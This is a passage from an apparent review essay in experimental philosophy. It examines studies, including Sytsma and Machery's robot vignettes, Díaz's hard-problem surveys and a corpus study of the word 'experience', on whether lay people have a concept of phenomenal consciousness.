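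The point about function is more serious. Sytsma and Machery had made essentially the same objection to Knobe and Prinz, and had conceded in 2009 that it might apply to their own robot too. In the later version of the story, Jimmy has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. The camera is obviously for seeing, but none of the listed parts is obviously for feeling pain. Participants may have concluded that Jimmy was built to see but not to feel pain.

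Sytsma can reply that the philosophers had the same information about the robot and still tended to deny that it saw red. If lay people count the robot as seeing red because it picks out the right box, they don't appear to require any experience beyond the performance. But some people who have the concept of phenomenal consciousness think that experience comes with the right functions. Such a person might believe that a machine with a working visual system has visual experiences, and that a machine without anything like a pain system has no pain. She would say that the robot sees red but doesn't feel pain, just as the lay people did, so the study can't distinguish her from someone who lacks the concept. Sytsma and Machery had themselves noted that people might have the concept and apply it by using functional or behavioural cues.

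Popular culture may also partly explain why people deny that robots feel pain. Fiala, Arico and Nichols call it effectively a platitude that robots are incapable of pain or emotion, and infer that people who reflect should resist ascribing mental states to robots in general. Sytsma replies that the platitude covers only pain and emotion, so it doesn't predict that people will deny that robots see. This is a good reply to their inference, but it also suggests a mundane explanation of the original result, that participants had often heard that robots don't feel and had heard nothing similar about whether they see.

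### How many kinds of state would be enough?

Wyrwa accepts that these experiments provide evidence about how lay people ascribe mental states, but not that they show whether lay people have a general concept of phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers apply that concept to perceptions, bodily sensations, emotions and mental images, and in some cases to thoughts and the sense of self. None of the sixteen papers Wyrwa lists on the subject covered more than three of these kinds of state, and none covered thoughts or the sense of self.

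Wyrwa argues that testing two or three kinds of mental state is not enough, because they have too much else in common. Seeing red and feeling pain both happen without effort, inform us about the physical world, and provide information that may matter for survival. If lay people had treated them alike, any of these features could have been the reason. As researchers add more kinds of state, fewer shared features remain besides the supposed phenomenal one.

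This argument is stronger against a positive finding than against the negative one that Sytsma reported. One mistake, such as calling an apple a mammal, is enough to show that someone hasn't grasped the concept of a mammal. Wyrwa considers this comparison and replies that researchers can ask people about mammals by name, whereas they have to ask about phenomenal consciousness through phrases such as "seeing red". Philosophers use that phrase for a phenomenal state by convention, but lay people may not, and philosophers themselves disagree about whether all perception is conscious. So the negative finding is weak because participants who said yes may not have been thinking of the state the philosophers had in mind, and not really because of the number of states tested.

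Wyrwa's remedy is a much broader test. Researchers would write one set of stories about agents to whom scholars of consciousness would ascribe phenomenal states, covering every kind from pain to the sense of self. A second set would be about agents to whom scholars would ascribe only non-phenomenal mental states. Examples in the literature include standing dispositions and the perception of images flashed too briefly for anyone to experience them. A pilot study could check that scholars read the stories as intended. Lay people would pass if they ascribed the phenomenal states in the first set and only non-phenomenal ones in the second.

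The test would be an improvement, but it depends on scholars agreeing. Philosophers still dispute whether there is anything it is like to think a thought, so a lay person who says there isn't should not fail the test for that reason. The philosophers in the robot study were divided even about seeing red. People can also share a concept while disagreeing about where it applies, as two people who both understand "alive" may disagree about viruses.

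Psychologists have asked about a broader range of states, though for other reasons. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) had more than 1,200 people compare pairs of characters, judging, for instance, whether a frog or a fetus was more capable of feeling hunger. As Reuter recounts, the capacities fell into two groups, one with hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other with planning, memory and thought. This looks much like the philosophers' division, but the study did not ask about seeing colours. Kara Weisman and colleagues (2017) asked each participant to rate a single entity, such as a beetle or a robot, on a long list of capacities. They found three groups, one that included hunger, pain and fear, another that included pride and embarrassment, and a third that included seeing, remembering and making choices. Bertram Malle found roughly the same three groups in 2019.

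The separate group for emotions need not worry a realist, since many philosophers think that emotions involve both feelings and judgements. Lay people's grouping of seeing with thinking is more awkward for realists, and is what Sytsma would predict. But Reuter points to several studies in which people grouped dreaming and vivid imagining more closely with feelings such as pain. He suggests that people may recognise colour experience as phenomenal when they attend to what goes on inside them rather than to a coloured object. If so, a story about a robot and a box directs their attention to the object instead of the experience. But people might also group dreams with pains because they think animals have both and machines have neither. A study that compared dreaming of red with seeing red, in animals as well as robots, would help to decide between these explanations.

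### Do lay people see a hard problem?

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Rodrigo Díaz assumed for the sake of argument that lay people can understand the concept of phenomenal consciousness, and asked whether they think such consciousness resists physical explanation. He used pain as the example because earlier studies suggested that it was the state most likely to bring out that intuition.

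In Díaz's first study, 58 people read that neuroscientists had linked pain to activity in one part of the brain, and that the exact location of this activity determined whether the pain felt throbbing or stabbing. They also read about the chemical composition of water. They then rated, from 1 to 6, whether brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and whether the feeling of pain just is brain activity, and answered matching questions about water and H2O. Philosophers have often claimed that the two cases differ, because H2O seems to explain everything about water while brain activity seems to leave out how pain feels. The average rating was 4.38 for both explanations. Participants agreed slightly less that pain is just brain activity (4.33) than that water is just H2O (4.59), but the difference was not significant. About four in five rated each claim about pain above 3.

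The stories might have nudged participants towards these answers, so Díaz ran a follow-up with 64 people. One group read the full stories, another read only the first paragraphs, and a third read no story. The amount of information made no significant difference, and large majorities again agreed with both claims about pain. But this time participants agreed significantly more with the claims about water than with those about pain. They may have sensed that pain is a harder case even though they thought science could handle it.

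An earlier study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo has the same ambiguity. They found that the more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less people thought that science would one day fully explain it. This suggests that lay people are inclined to see a hard problem. But Sytsma and Ozdemir pointed out that the average answer was above the midpoint for the vast majority of items, so most participants expected science to succeed. As with the robot, the conclusion depends on whether one compares the answers with each other or with the midpoint.

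Díaz ran two further studies, telling participants in one of them that the relation between pain and brain activity was controversial. Díaz concluded that such intuitions are not widespread, and that when people do have them, the causes are unrelated to the nature of consciousness. This counts against the idea that anyone acquainted with pain will see a hard problem. It is much weaker evidence for premise 4, because many philosophers who believe in phenomenal consciousness think it is a brain process, and they would also agree with Díaz's statements.

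Some evidence points the other way. Sytsma and Melissa Snater (2021) asked people to imagine that scientists had made an exact physical duplicate of their body, including the brain, and to say what the duplicate could do. The average rating was 4.25 out of 7 for feeling pain when injured and 3.98 for having dreams. Reuter calls this quite strong support for the view that lay people are intuitive dualists, but notes that Sytsma and Snater did not ask about physical traits for comparison. Both averages are also close to the middle of the scale, so participants may have been unsure what the duplicate could do.

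## What lay people mean by "seeing red" and "experience"

Several critics of the robot study, including Bryce Huebner and Chalmers, think that "see red" has two readings. On the informational reading, the robot Jimmy sees red if he can tell red things from other things, as he does when he picks out the right box. On the phenomenal reading, he sees red only if he has an experience of redness. The lay people who said that Jimmy saw red may have had the informational reading in mind, much as people sometimes say that a car's parking camera sees the wall behind it, though few of them mean that the camera has visual experiences. If so, and if philosophers used the phenomenal reading, the two groups were answering different questions.

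This is the ambiguity objection, and it can also explain the lay answers about pain. "Feel pain" has no common informational use, so people asked whether Jimmy felt pain had to consider whether he had the experience. Someone who has the concept of phenomenal consciousness and thinks robots aren't phenomenally conscious could therefore say that Jimmy saw red but didn't feel pain. The lay answers would then not support premise 4, that lay people lack the concept.

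Sytsma and Machery first replied with data they already had. If lay people recognised both readings, some should have used each, and their answers about red should have formed two clusters, but the answers did not cluster this way. Philosophers who denied that Jimmy saw red explained their answers in ways that suggested the phenomenal reading, but lay people who denied it did not. Sytsma later added that lay people who said Jimmy saw red did not tend to explain that he had merely processed information about colour.

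The point about clusters works only if the participants divided between the two readings. A story about sorting boxes might have led nearly all of them to the informational reading, which would produce a single cluster. The participants' explanations are better evidence. Someone who denies that Jimmy saw red, although he found the red box, must think seeing requires more than detection, so a lay concept of experience should appear in their explanation. But a short explanation such as "he's only a machine" would fit either reading.

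### Where lay people put colours and pains

In *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness*, Sytsma tries to remove the ambiguity altogether. He argues that it comes mainly from the word "red", not "see". The objection depends on a distinction between physical red, such as the way a surface reflects light, and phenomenal red, the colour as we experience it. On the naive view, which doesn't make this distinction, the red we see is on the tomato and stays there when nobody is looking. The only red for Jimmy to see, on this view, is the red on the box in front of him.

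The paper offers little evidence that lay people hold this view. Besides Tye's remark about common sense, Sytsma quotes Natika Newton, who writes that colours appear to the naive subject to be properties of external objects. He also quotes Paul Skokowski's prediction that a child looking at a daffodil, if asked where the yellow is, will reply "on the daffodil". Sytsma adds that his own conversations with children convinced him. A footnote mentions early survey results, without figures, in which most people placed colours in or on objects. Most also denied that two people could have inverted spectra, with one seeing as green what the other saw as red. Apart from the footnote, this is the kind of evidence that Sytsma and Machery found inadequate when philosophers used it to claim that lay people have a concept of consciousness.

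Sytsma and others have since studied the question properly. According to Wyrwa's summary of the resulting view, a pain stays in the damaged part of the body even if no one feels it. Pain is a more surprising case than colour because many philosophers think an unfelt pain is a contradiction in terms. If a footballer breaks a toe but notices nothing until the final whistle, and the toe contained a pain all along, the pain was not a feeling.

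Wyrwa lists alternatives to this account of pain by Emma Borg and colleagues, by Michelle Liu, and by Liu and Colin Klein. Borg and colleagues think the everyday notion of pain has several strands, which may conflict. People might then treat a pain as something in the toe when they talk to a doctor and as a feeling when they take a painkiller. If so, lay people have no settled view of pain for the naive account to describe.

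Sytsma uses the naive view to explain the original results, arguing that people think there is red for Jimmy to see but no pain for him to feel. This does not explain why they think there is no pain in a robot that has just received an electric shock. They may just be relying on the platitude that robots don't feel, which believers in phenomenal consciousness could also accept.

The naive view also doesn't show that "see" has only one meaning. Everyone agrees that smoke is outside the mind, yet many people would say that a smoke alarm detects smoke but doesn't smell it. They could likewise think that redness is on the box and still distinguish seeing it from detecting it.

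The naive view's challenge to obviousness, though, doesn't depend on the robot. If colours look as though they are on objects, then looking at a tomato doesn't make it evident that redness belongs to a mental state, whatever people mean by "sees red", and premise 2 requires that it be evident. This may be the strongest argument in the paper, but it doesn't work against realists who, like Schwitzgebel, avoid premise 2.

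### "Saw" or "detected"

Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that participants had said Jimmy saw red because they had no other way to credit him with finding the right box. They therefore asked people to select the statements that seemed right from a list about either Jimmy or the human Timmy: he "detected green", "saw green", "located the green box", "identified the green box" and "moved the red box". The last one checked whether people had read the story, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose it. Of those who remained, only 7 of 25 (28%) selected "Jimmy saw green", whereas 16 of 28 (57%) selected "Timmy saw green".

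Sytsma found the result for Timmy suspicious. A normal human who picks out a green box has surely seen green, yet only half of the participants agreed that Timmy had even detected it. The list of statements seemed to discourage agreement. The statements with "detected" and "saw" may have sounded odd because they mentioned only a colour, while the others mentioned a box. People who took "detected" and "saw" to mean the same thing may also have chosen only "detected", because it came first.

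Sytsma ran four follow-ups with blue as the target colour. He recruited only people with little or no training in philosophy and changed the list slightly each time.

| Study | Wording and order | Participants | Chose "Jimmy saw ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiala, Arico and Nichols | "saw green", after "detected green" | 53 | 28% |
| Follow-up 1 | "saw blue", after "detected blue" | 90 | 42% |
| Follow-up 2 | "saw the blue box", after "detected the blue box" | 100 | just over half |
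| Follow-up 3 | "saw the blue box" first, "detected the blue box" fourth | 85 | a larger majority |
| Follow-up 4 | no "detected" statement | 127 | a significant majority |

The participant numbers include the people who read about Timmy. Sytsma's reported test statistic for the last study implies that 44 of 64 people, or about 69%, said that Jimmy saw the blue box.

Only the last study produced a majority significantly above chance, and for that study Sytsma had removed "detected", the critics' main alternative. Nichols had suggested the change himself. Participants could still say that Jimmy had located or identified the box, so they did not need "saw" to give him credit for the task. The third follow-up kept "detected" and still found a majority for "saw", which suggests that the low figure in the original study came largely from how the list was written.

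It is less clear that the follow-ups answer the ambiguity objection. In the third one, people chose "saw" and "detected" at rates that did not differ significantly, and Sytsma thinks participants may treat the two words as synonyms in this context. But a critic who says lay people used "saw" to mean "detected" would expect the same result. Sytsma thinks they have no other reading of "saw", while the critic thinks they have one and didn't use it here. People would say yes to this story on either reading, so their answers can't show who is right.

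### Peressini's experiencers

Anthony Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, questioned the use of robots in these surveys because asking whether a robot sees red may make sense only to people who already think of robots as having experiences. Peressini therefore separated the question of whether something is an "experiencer" from the question of whether a particular mental state is an experience. Participants read that each human being has an "inner life" and that there is something it is like to be each of us. They also read that thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines have no inner life, even though they can monitor conditions around them.

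Peressini found that lay people do not understand experience in terms of qualia as philosophers usually conceive of them, which fits Sytsma's view. But he also found that their intuitions support a conception of qualia that is "physical rather than metaphysical". Sytsma replied in 2018 that the new data do not undermine the conclusion of the robot study. Wyrwa, citing an earlier discussion by Sytsma, objects that Peressini told participants how to understand the word "experiencer", so the study measured how they used a concept they had just learned.

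That objection is fair if the question is whether lay people already have the concept. It is less damaging to a realist like Schwitzgebel, who expects people to pick up the concept from examples. Peressini's participants received examples, but also the phrase "something it is like" and the idea of an inner life, so they may have learned some theory along with the distinction.

Peressini's later paper, *There is nothing it is like to see red* (2018), argues that philosophers are wrong to apply "something it is like" to single mental states, and that it applies instead to a whole creature. If that is right, a survey about seeing red would be the wrong test for the concept, since lay people might have a firm idea of which creatures are experiencers without sorting mental states as philosophers do. Sytsma could accept this without giving up his conclusion. The new scientists sort mental states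 by whether they have qualia, so a concept that applies only to whole creatures is not the one they claim everybody has.

### Replacing "see" with "experience"

Critics had also suggested that "experience" would bring out the phenomenal reading better than "see" and "feel". Chalmers himself uses "experience" more or less interchangeably with "phenomenal consciousness". *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir 2019), a cross-cultural extension of the robot study, added versions that asked whether the human or the robot experienced red or pain. Lay people tended to say that the robot experienced red but not pain, just as they had with "see" and "feel". Later, in Ozdemir's thesis and in Sytsma and Snater's research, people similarly judged that physical and robotic duplicates of a person could both see colours and experience sights and sounds.

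To keep the ambiguity objection after this, a critic has to say that "experience red" has an informational reading too. Chalmers more or less accepts this in his 2020 reply, where he admits surprise and says that "experience red" and "see red" are "less different than I thought". But he argues that most words in this area have several meanings, so people could have the concept of phenomenal consciousness even if no word expresses it unambiguously. He also suggests there that people may have separate concepts for pain and for colour experience. "Experience red" is an odd phrase, and some participants may have taken it as a pompous way of saying "see red".

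Chalmers may be right that lay people can have the concept without using the word to express it. But his reply would let a realist dismiss almost any survey result that seemed to show they lack the concept. If every suitable word also has a non-phenomenal reading, a realist can always say that participants chose that reading. A better test would use a case in which there is no colour to detect. People who stare at a green square and then look at a white wall see a pinkish patch, although nothing on the wall is pink. Researchers could ask whether a robot might see such a patch. If lay people said no, but still said that the robot saw the red box, this would suggest that they do distinguish having a visual experience from detecting a colour.

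### "Experience" in everyday English

Philosophers such as Schwitzgebel claim that "experience" often refers to phenomenal consciousness in normal English. Schwitzgebel also allows for other uses, such as "twenty years of teaching experience". In *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer tested the claim against the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a collection of about a billion words from sources such as newspapers, blogs and subtitles. They took random samples of 100 uses of "experience" and 100 of "experiences" from its non-academic sections, and compared them with samples of the same size from its academic sections and from ten leading philosophy journals.

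Both researchers independently sorted all 600 uses into categories based on dictionary definitions, and they chose the same main category 93% of the time. They discussed the cases where they disagreed and dropped ten that remained ambiguous, along with two duplicates.

In the non-academic sample, only 3 of 98 uses of "experience" referred to a mental state or episode. Forty-three referred to knowledge or skill, or to how someone had acquired it, as in "work a couple years to get experience". Forty referred to events or situations, such as the "small-school experience" that a student named Curtis wanted. The plural "experiences" referred to events in 91 of 97 cases and to something mental in only two. Sytsma and Fischer describe all five mental uses as at least quasi-academic. One is in a quotation from the psychoanalyst Harry Stack Sullivan, and another is in a discussion of a philosopher's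 work on near-death experiences.

Philosophers of mind use "experience" very differently from ordinary English speakers. In their articles, 19 of 29 uses of "experience" and 37 of 43 uses of "experiences" were mental. The rest of philosophy was closer to ordinary English, at least for the singular, where 16 of 68 uses were mental.

The contrast is large, but it partly depends on how the coders distinguished an event from someone's awareness of it. When a speaker says of a water birth, "It was a great experience", Sytsma and Fischer take the experience to be the birth. In an earlier book, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka took this use of the word to refer to "people's subjective awareness of something that is happening to them". On her reading, many of the uses that Sytsma and Fischer counted as events refer at least partly to something mental. She does not side with the realists, since in *From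 ‘Consciousness’ to ‘I Think, I Feel, I Know’* (2019) she considers phenomenal consciousness "a philosopher's construct". Sytsma had also been arguing against a folk concept of phenomenal consciousness for more than a decade, so coders with no stake in the result would have been more convincing.

However, Wierzbicka's reading would not fully support the realists. An experience in this sense is usually something out of the ordinary that affects the person, like a birth or a first visit to the pyramids, whereas philosophers also apply the word to a glance at a red rose.

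Chalmers points out that one can "experience disappointment and experience a concert", and concludes that in his dialect "experience" covers both feeling and seeing. Sytsma and Fischer answer that a concert is a public event, and that going to one involves much more than seeing things. They suspect that philosophers who already think of perception in terms of phenomenal states hear "experience" as a name for those states.

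Sytsma and Fischer find a similar shift in an essay by the philosopher David Lewis. The saying that experience is the best teacher ordinarily means that people learn by doing things, but Lewis interprets it to mean that having an experience is the best way, or perhaps the only way, to know what that experience is like. Sytsma and Fischer admit that their account of how philosophers came to misread the ordinary word is speculative.

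### Does a missing word mean a missing concept?

English, unlike German, has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, but English speakers have no trouble with the concept. Sytsma's own argument allows for an implicit concept, so the corpus study can't show that lay people lack one. Sytsma and Fischer accept this, grant that other languages might have a word for the concept, and claim only to have helped shift the burden of proof.

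Sytsma and Fischer's argument is stronger against realists who expect phenomenal consciousness, as a central feature of mental life, to have an ordinary name and who propose "experience". These realists have lost a piece of evidence. Sytsma and Fischer also suggest that, if we should expect an ordinary name, the lack of one is a reason to doubt that phenomenal consciousness exists, although they don't think their study alone would justify that conclusion.

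They also looked for other candidates, using a computer model of two online philosophy encyclopedias to find words that occur in similar contexts to "experience". It produced "perception", "awareness" and "sensation". In ordinary English, the first two mostly concern noticing or understanding things. "Sensation" is a better candidate, but lay people don't seem to count seeing a colour as a sensation. Philosophy encyclopedias are a strange place to look for a lay term, though, because the model could find only words that philosophers use in a similar way.

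The concept might also exist in only some languages. Wierzbicka thinks that "consciousness" and "experience" are untranslatable English words, and that Chalmers should not rely on them to describe human beings in general. This is a problem for realists who argue from English usage, but it also means that we can learn little from Sytsma and Fischer's results about people who speak other languages.

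English speakers express "the day after tomorrow" with a phrase rather than a single word, and they may do the same for phenomenal consciousness, most obviously with "what it is like". Farrell argues in *‘What it is like’ talk is not technical talk* that philosophers who use this phrase are not using technical language. People ask what it is like to give birth or to have a twin, and a search for the word "experience" would miss those questions.

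The philosopher Peter Hacker thinks that when we ask what something was like, we are asking about a person's attitude to it, such as whether they found it pleasant. Asked what parenthood is like, a new parent might answer "exhausting", but most people have no comparable answer when asked what it was like to see a red box. If Hacker is right, the everyday phrase "what it is like" doesn't cover all the states that philosophers call phenomenally conscious. A corpus study could check whether people ever use the phrase for seeing a colour.
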